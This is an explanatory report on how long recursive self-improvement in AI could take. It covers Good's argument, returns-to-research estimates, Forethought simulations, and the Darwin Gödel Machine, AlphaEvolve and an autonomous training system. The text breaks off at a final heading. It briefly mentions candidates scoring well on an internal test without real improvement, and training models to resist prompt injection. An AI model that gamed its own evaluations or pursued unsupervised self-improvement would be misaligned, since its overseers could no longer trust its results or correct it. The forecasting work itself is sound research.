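# How long recursive self-improvement in AI would take

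## What is recursive self-improvement, and which periods of time are in dispute?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce even better ones. A weak form is already under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate the research as well. One question is how long it would take to get from AI doing much of the research to AI sustaining progress by itself. Another is how long the gains would take to arrive after that. The answers could differ by decades.

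The word "self" is a little misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes improvement spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. Definitions also vary in how much of the work AI has to do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic uses the term to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is far broader, and includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement has already begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, so a forecast of when it will start means little unless it specifies a definition.

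### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

People usually trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded, in a passage that Ord quotes, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument relies on repetition, with each machine building the next.

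Repetition produces a series of ever better machines, but it does not determine how much better each one is or how long each takes to build. If the first machine designs a successor 20 per cent more capable than itself, and the gain then halves each round to 10 per cent, 5 per cent and so on, every machine is more capable than its designer, as Good supposed, but capability levels off about 46 per cent above the first machine's. If every round instead brings the full 20 per cent and takes two years, capability grows without limit, but the growth rate stays constant. The growth rate rises only if the proportional gains get bigger or the rounds get shorter, and Good gave no argument that either would happen.

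Later writers tried to fill the gap. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into premises, each with its own time limit. One premise is that AI will go from human level to beyond the most intelligent human, and another is that it will then go far beyond that. Chalmers allowed "decades" for each step and called that conservative. The argument also assumes that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that Chalmers argues only briefly for this assumption.

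The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a timetable in 1985. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level AI researchers who themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. The timetable depends on each doubling needing the same amount of work as the last, and Ord points out that real chips have needed more and more labour and capital for each one. Chalmers also observes that faster thinking and better thinking are logically independent, so either could grow explosively without the other.

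### Four ideas that often share one name

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that people use the term inconsistently, and they define four narrower ones.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. For example, better chips run better software for designing the next chips. Most technologies arguably have such loops, so we can infer very little about how fast AI will improve from finding one there.

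Research is *automatable* when AI can, by itself, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers and at the same cost. Laboratories might still employ people then, because new practices spread slowly or regulation requires it.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is more demanding, because it requires AI systems to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. A laboratory whose models improve faster every year because it buys more chips every year does not qualify. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either, since each gain in capability has to add more to research than the rising difficulty of research takes away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore places the onset at a tipping point in this balance, not at any particular level of intelligence.

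Most people now use *intelligence explosion* to mean a self-sustaining acceleration that fits many years of progress at the earlier pace into a year or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, as in Solomonoff's example. Few people expect that literally, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field does, since some limit would intervene first. But growth can be very fast without becoming infinite.

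Good's argument goes directly from automated research to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues single it out for this because diminishing returns or a shortage of a necessary input could prevent automated research from leading to an explosion.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers currently make one. Developers start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the network predicts human-made text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Several stages of fine-tuning follow. Some teach the model to follow instructions. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training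 strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, such as writing code that passed its tests. These later stages have started to overtake pretraining as the most expensive part of the process.

Developers then freeze the parameters and release the model. The model can reason at length, search for information and use tools, but ordinary use doesn't change its parameters. New skills that depend on changing them require more training. An improvement cycle is one round of research, training and testing that produces a better model. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that the main training run alone takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

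AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. *Training compute* goes into the final model. *Experiment compute* goes into testing research ideas, most of which never reach a product. *Inference compute* runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They found no data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research. The distinction matters because even with enough inference compute to run a million AI researchers, a laboratory could still lack the compute for their experiments.

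One source of progress besides more compute is greater *algorithmic efficiency*, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. If a model of some fixed quality took 900 units of compute to train last year and takes 300 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that count other kinds of improvement are higher.

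In economics, an *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and its algorithmic efficiency then improves 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stayed at 0.5, doubling the staff would speed up progress by only about 41 per cent, because 2 to the power of 0.5 is about 1.41. Elasticities can change, and they tend to fall when another input runs short.

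### Learning from data and improving the method

The great majority of progress so far has been *learning-driven gains*, in which people set up a training process, supply or approve the data and tasks, and get a more capable model. In *self-driven improvement*, AI systems choose, carry out and judge the changes themselves, including changes to the method of improvement.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows why the difference matters. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself, a feedback loop in which better play produced better games to learn from. But AlphaZero's design stayed fixed throughout, as Genewein and colleagues note, and the training made it no better at designing programs that learn.

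Genewein and colleagues call improvement through reusable data "memetic", by analogy with human culture, and improvement through code and designs "genetic". AI already contributes to both. Automated searches for better network designs are a modest example of genetic improvement, though people still set the goals. Anthropic describes a more advanced case in which AI agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the work was only partly self-driven.

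### The two periods

The *transition period* runs from when AI does a large share of AI research to when acceleration becomes self-sustaining. The second period runs from then until AI has produced some stated amount of progress, such as ten years' worth at the earlier pace.

Forethought, a research group, similarly distinguishes the suddenness of the change from the initial speed-up. Suddenness is the number of months or years it takes to move from human-driven to AI-driven progress. The initial speed-up is how much faster AI-driven progress is at first than human-driven progress was at the end. Forethought defines the change using elasticities, which measure how much research speeds up when labour grows by 1 per cent. The change begins when the elasticity for AI labour passes a tenth of that for human labour, and ends when it passes nine tenths. Forethought admits that these cut-offs are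 arbitrary, but for any such choice the change could take anything from months to decades, and the pace of progress could double or rise a hundredfold during it.

However, Forethought's end point can come before the transition period ends. It marks the arrival of AI-driven progress, and Forethought treats whether that progress then accelerates as a separate question. AI might do nearly all the research for years while progress is fast but steady, and the transition would still be going on.

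Some invented dates show how freely the two periods can vary. Year 0 is when AI first does a large share of the research.

| Case | Acceleration sustains itself from | Ten earlier years' worth of progress complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods short | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| Long transition, fast gains | Year 20 | Year 21 |
| Short transition, slow gains | Year 1 | Year 9 |
| Both periods long | Year 20 | Year 28 |

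Progress can accelerate gradually. If its pace rises by 5 per cent a year, progress that would have taken ten years at the original pace takes about eight. To fit the same progress into one year, the pace would have to grow at a constant rate from its original level to about 37 times that level by the year's end. Both cases count as self-sustaining acceleration, but only the faster one is an explosion.

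Even if the transition is long, learning-driven gains could transform AI long before its progress sustains itself. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware, more spending and better algorithms together raise effective compute (the amount of hardware, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) about tenfold a year. Comparing the lengths of the two periods doesn't show which brings more progress.

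This report examines the claim that the transition to runaway AI progress could last longer than the rapid gains that follow. In the online essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, AI automates the building of new models in 2028–2032, but runaway progress may not follow until 2040–2050. The essay argues that models reason very quickly but learn deep new skills only when the next model is trained, while growth in compute slows. Once compute has grown another thousandfold, breakthroughs that would otherwise have taken centuries would take months. The essay presents the long wait as a late bound on takeoff, and its author gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032.

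The rival claim is that both periods are short. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Better software needs no new factories, so each improved system can contribute to further research almost at once. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stay near their historical estimates and no other bottleneck appears. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary and list possible obstacles, including diminishing returns, scarce compute, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs.

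Both claims allow for very fast gains once acceleration takes hold. They differ mostly on how long it will take to start, which depends on whether better software can start it with the computing power available within a few years or might need vastly more.

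## Do systems that improve themselves also get better at improving?

For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, AI systems have to get better at making improvements. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to a system the "improver". A system can do better at its tasks round after round while its improver follows the same fixed procedure, so better task performance doesn't establish that the system has become better at improving itself.

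Suppose an agent's test score rises from 20 to 30, 40 and then 50 over three rounds. The improver may have got better, or the same improver may have had more time. To tell which, researchers could give the original improver and the latest one the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a different distinction, between bounded refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded refinement improves a system against a fixed external test. Open-ended self-improvement has no such test and also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. Nearly all the papers study bounded refinement, usually with automatic scoring of each change and human audits of the results.

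The improver in a bounded system could still get better. A laboratory might use the same test for years, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, while its AI researchers found savings faster and faster. So the scarcity of open-ended systems doesn't rule out acceleration.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for running commands and editing files. Each round has four steps:

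1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few working offspring have the best chance.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

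The agents could change their tools and their way of working. The underlying language model, the tasks, the model that diagnosed failures and the rules for choosing which agent to modify all stayed the same. Agents could therefore get better at writing modifications, but the system couldn't get better at making that choice.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The agents had learned techniques such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts and having a model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

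| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row comes closest to testing the improver. When the starting agent wrote every modification, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-modification accounts for at most 11 points of the gain. The archive mattered more, since the system made almost no progress without it, and the archive was a fixed procedure that people had designed.

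Another result is more direct evidence that the system got better at making improvements. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every modification. Some of this advantage may have come from heavier use of the model, since the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the restricted one about $10,000.

When the part of the system that makes modifications was held fixed, the gains tapered off quickly. The full system, which could also modify that part, kept finding improvements for longer. This suggests that self-modification postponed the slowdown, but it falls well short of gains that grow with each round. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains, and they say the underlying model limits what the system can achieve.

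The improvements also varied in how well they carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent's code raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent that the system developed for Polyglot using OpenAI's o3-mini added only 1.3 percentage points with one Claude model and 1.2 with another. Some of its changes may have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

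The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. Other systems relax this assumption or allow changes to more of the improvement process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent that is mediocre at coding can therefore count as a good parent if its descendants are excellent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the modification procedure itself and have shown gains in several domains. Those gains alone don't show whether the edited procedure would outperform the original on an equal budget.

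### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs but leaves most of itself unchanged. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains that people decide what to improve and the system works out how. A user supplies a working program, marks the sections that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, gives it to language models along with earlier attempts and their scores, and asks for edits. It then runs and scores the edited program, and stores promising results for later rounds.

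The language models, the goal and the scoring function stay fixed during a run, but the improver can change a little because the models can suggest new instructions for themselves. These instructions evolve in a separate database.

AlphaEvolve has improved the systems that Google uses to build AI. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small and heavily used program in the training of the Gemini models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's method for scheduling data-centre tasks recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

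AlphaEvolve is part of a real feedback loop. It runs on Gemini models, it has cut Gemini's training time, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with stronger models. But a 1% cut contributes little to the loop. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%.

Gains on a single mathematical problem tended to shrink. Early search programs made large gains from simple or random starting points, while later ones fine-tuned solutions that were already nearly optimal. Such solutions leave little room for improvement, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the improver had got worse.

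AlphaEvolve is far better at improving code than its predecessor, FunSearch, but people, not FunSearch, designed it. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of outputs from a language model rather than millions, and can change hundreds of lines of code rather than at most 10 to 20. It also benefits from better models, whereas FunSearch got no benefit from larger ones.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for managing a cache (data stored for fast access), work of a kind that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These examples show that AlphaEvolve is useful in more places, but they don't measure whether the same amount of computing now finds bigger improvements than it did in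 2025.

### A system that trains models

The most advanced published system that Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it changes a model's parameters. It ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks, with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The resulting model placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

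Partway through, new candidates kept setting records on the system's internal test without improving on the external one. The system responded by treating a record internal score as evidence against a candidate. This changed how it searched for improvements, so it is better evidence about the system's ability to find them than the final score is. But people had still chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try. With only four rounds, it would also be hard to establish whether the rounds were becoming more or less productive.

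Public evidence probably lags behind what the leading laboratories can do. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what those laboratories publish, and the 2025 experiments used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger models might well turn small gains in the improver into large ones, but the published experiments haven't shown this.

Chen and colleagues suggest that mature systems may accumulate tested procedures while the underlying model's raw ability grows much more slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description, since all its gains came from better tools and workflows around an unchanged model. But even procedures can be slow to accumulate. The survey cites an analysis of repeated research campaigns in which the systems' behaviour improved but they accumulated no knowledge of method.

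### Narrow and broad capabilities

Self-improvement has worked best where a reliable test exists. Chen and colleagues rank the tests from strongest to weakest: formal proof checkers, running the code, the judgement of another AI model, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Stronger tests have generally come with greater improvement, although Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise it again.

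Some AI research is easy to test in this way. A researcher can run a new kernel, check its output and time it. A decision about which research direction deserves a year of work is much harder to check. One benchmark in the survey used 1,099 research proposals submitted to a machine-learning conference and reviewers' scores for their soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals.

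Cunningham and colleagues allow for this unevenness by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. In their model, broad capabilities raise economic output, but only narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's usefulness elsewhere.

How fast broad capabilities improve depends on how much each efficiency gain adds to them. Suppose a doubling of efficiency at first adds 10 points to an AI system's scores in both programming and legal work. Later doublings might still add 10 points in programming but only 5, then 2, in legal work. AI research could then keep accelerating while legal ability levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of data may hold AI back in other practical areas.

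They also call the clean split a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and progress there could eventually lead to progress in work that is harder to check.

If narrow skills are enough to run AI research, acceleration could begin long before AI can do most other jobs. But if good research also depends on judgement that nobody can test quickly, it may require broader skills, and the transition period could be much longer.

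### Why a growth spurt can end

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. This could produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because the remaining costs lie in parts that AI can't improve.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each costing 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them.

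| Improvement in the part AI can change | Cost of that part | Cost of the other part | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times cheaper | 5 | 50 | 55 | 1.8-fold |
| 100 times cheaper | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 1.98-fold |
| Free | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2-fold |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, but the next, which may be just as impressive technically, adds only about 9%. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the part that AI can't change, and A₂ is the efficiency of the part that it can. As A₂ grows, 1/A₂ approaches zero, so A approaches A₁. At the start, a 1% cut in the resources used by the part that AI can change lowers the total by 0.5%. After both tenfold improvements, another 1% cut lowers it by only about 0.01%.

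A spurt can also end because a part nears its natural limit. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

The size of the spurt depends heavily on the share of the original cost that AI can't reduce. In the table that share is half, so the maximum gain is twofold. At 10% it would be tenfold, and at 1% a hundredfold. The limit disappears if AI learns to improve that part too or finds a training method that doesn't need it. Cunningham and colleagues guess that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. The transition could then consist of several spurts with slower periods between them. People inside a laboratory might find it hard to tell the start of a temporary spurt from the start of lasting acceleration.

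### Could data run short?

Data could be something AI can't easily improve. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case for this and the main reply to it.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that a lack of data will slow the automation of AI research. This research draws on many skills that people learn through experience, including designing experiments, coordinating large projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has carried out, so even models that learn more from each example would lack the examples they need.

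Collecting the necessary data could be slow. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI system's questions. He suspects it would take months to gather enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. These delays could add several years.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, describes a similar shortage today. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Some of the company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Building these environments requires experts in such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that rushing the work produces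 "slop".

The reply to concerns about scarce data is that AI can make its own training tasks and tests. A model can write many mathematics or programming problems, discard any whose answers fail a check, and use the rest to train its successor. Tom Davidson of Forethought also expects AI developers to find much more data-efficient ways of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such learning is possible. In this view, AI research is the easiest place to start because code can be checked and the experts already work at the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

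There is good evidence for part of this reply. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of another copy's ability, and both improve without any tasks written by people. This works very well when a program can check the answers, but it tends to break down if the system admits bad training data or if its rewards stop reflecting real performance. The problem-setter can also settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards but teach little. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade. Practical systems can avoid this by adding some outside data, but nobody has established how little is enough.

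The disagreement over data is therefore largely about how much of AI research is checkable. Self-made tasks should improve AI a great deal at programming and optimising algorithms. The case is much weaker for choosing research directions or running large projects, where a model can't easily check whether its practice tasks teach the right lesson. If those skills are essential to AI research, a shortage of data would lengthen the transition period. If data is scarce only for other work, such as medicine or manufacturing, acceleration could begin without delay but take longer to reach those fields.

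## When would automated AI research keep accelerating by itself?

Even fully automated research keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds more to research than the rising difficulty of research takes away.

### The Jones equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 in a study of economic growth. For AI research it reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

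A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. (The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24% unless research effort rises.

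Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, because steady progress in them has taken more and more research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, the number of AI researchers depends on A. If a gain in efficiency halves the computing power each one needs, the laboratory can run twice as many. R is then proportional to A, and substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1, slows down if r is below 1, and stays at a constant exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

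Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because A only makes AI researchers cheaper to run. The AI researchers could also make themselves cleverer, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

Researchers can estimate the ratio r from the history of human research, before AI does all the work, provided that AI effort works in much the same way as human effort. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow in proportion, so algorithmic efficiency A doubles λ/β times each time total research effort R doubles. This number is r, the *returns to research*.

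### How long ten doublings would take

Knowing that r is above 1 doesn't help much in estimating how long progress would take. In the table below, λ is 0.6, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and efficiency doubles ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

| β | λ−β | r | Time for each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 13% less than the one before | 1.7 months | 35 months |
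| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Always the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 15% more than the one before | 21 months | 121 months |

Even in the accelerating case, the whole improvement takes almost three years, and the first year or so would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. The starting pace matters just as much as whether progress accelerates. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every total would be one-sixth as long. The slowing case would then finish in about 20 months, well before an accelerating case whose first doubling took six months.

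r doesn't determine the speed of acceleration either. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but λ−β would be only 0.1 and the ten doublings would take about 45 months.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 46 months even with infinitely many doublings, so the equation, like Solomonoff's timetable, reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that if each doubling of A added a fixed amount to the growth rate, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor, growth would accelerate forever without A ever becoming infinite. Nobody has data good enough to distinguish these two forms of the equation.

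### Estimating the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. The best data came from image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI, a research group, compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

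Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave these less weight because they are less relevant to today's leading AI systems.

These figures measure only efficiency, so they miss gains from better fine-tuning, better tools and new abilities. Eth and Davidson adjusted for those gains and put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year and some of the historical gains may have depended on that growth. They concluded that self-sustaining acceleration was "at least decently likely" after full automation.

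A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill is a little more favourable to acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who rely on it, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But both this analysis and the earlier one measure research effort by the number of researchers, which is crude. If the average newcomer was less productive than existing researchers, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and r was higher than estimated. Far more computing power per researcher would have the opposite effect.

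Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

### Simulating the years after automation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these estimates into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and computing power stays fixed from then on. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers.

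Their central estimate of r is 1.2, which they reached by adjusting the figure for image recognition several times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to design for | 1.7 |
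| Easier improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because adjustments that nearly triple r happen to offset others that cut it by more than two-thirds. Each adjustment involves a good deal of judgement, and leaving out the last two would put r at 3. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6.

Three other inputs vary between runs. Software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Software improvements can add the equivalent of another 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates before they reach their limits, and r falls steadily to zero along the way. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by 11% to 52%.

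In about 60% of the simulation runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. The progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent overall rate. Half of that progress came from growing compute, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress.

The initial speed-up accounts for much of this result. An eightfold speed-up in software that lasted a year would deliver four years of AI progress without any acceleration. By contrast, when the other inputs take their central values, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster, and r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limits. Several years of progress could therefore fit into one even if the acceleration soon ended. Fitting ten years into one is much harder, and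 generally requires distant limits and an r that stays high until software gets close to them.

That makes the evidence for the initial speed-up important, but the evidence is thin. Forethought drew partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct answers implied that software progress would become about 10 times faster, while their answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier improvements. They say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", and consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain.

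The main simulation does not estimate how long full automation takes to arrive. Another version assumes that AI's contribution builds up over five years. In that version, the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because it starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

### When AI does only part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also applies while people still do some of the work. It multiplies the returns to research by two other elasticities:

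(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. If the product of these three effects is above 1, each cycle more than offsets the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 7 points when its training compute triples, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

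With returns of 1, the next tripling of efficiency requires three times as much research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, the 7 points gained from the last tripling have to supply that increase, so each point must add about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

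The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff who used a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

This 9% is based on people's impressions that their own productivity rose fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give only about 4%. Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, since experiments need computing power as well as labour.

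### Why the gap may be closing

The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points were probably worth more than the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues similarly observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The gain per point could have varied widely around the average. If the first 8 of the 16 points made staff only 30% more productive, the other 8 would have had to about triple their productivity, a gain of about 15% per point, which is roughly the threshold. Nobody has measured how the gain was distributed.

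In tests of which research step to take next, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution is still below the threshold but probably approaching it.

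OpenAI's hundredfold rise can support either side, though. It suggests that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, but it also means that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithms are improving correspondingly faster, the returns to research are below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

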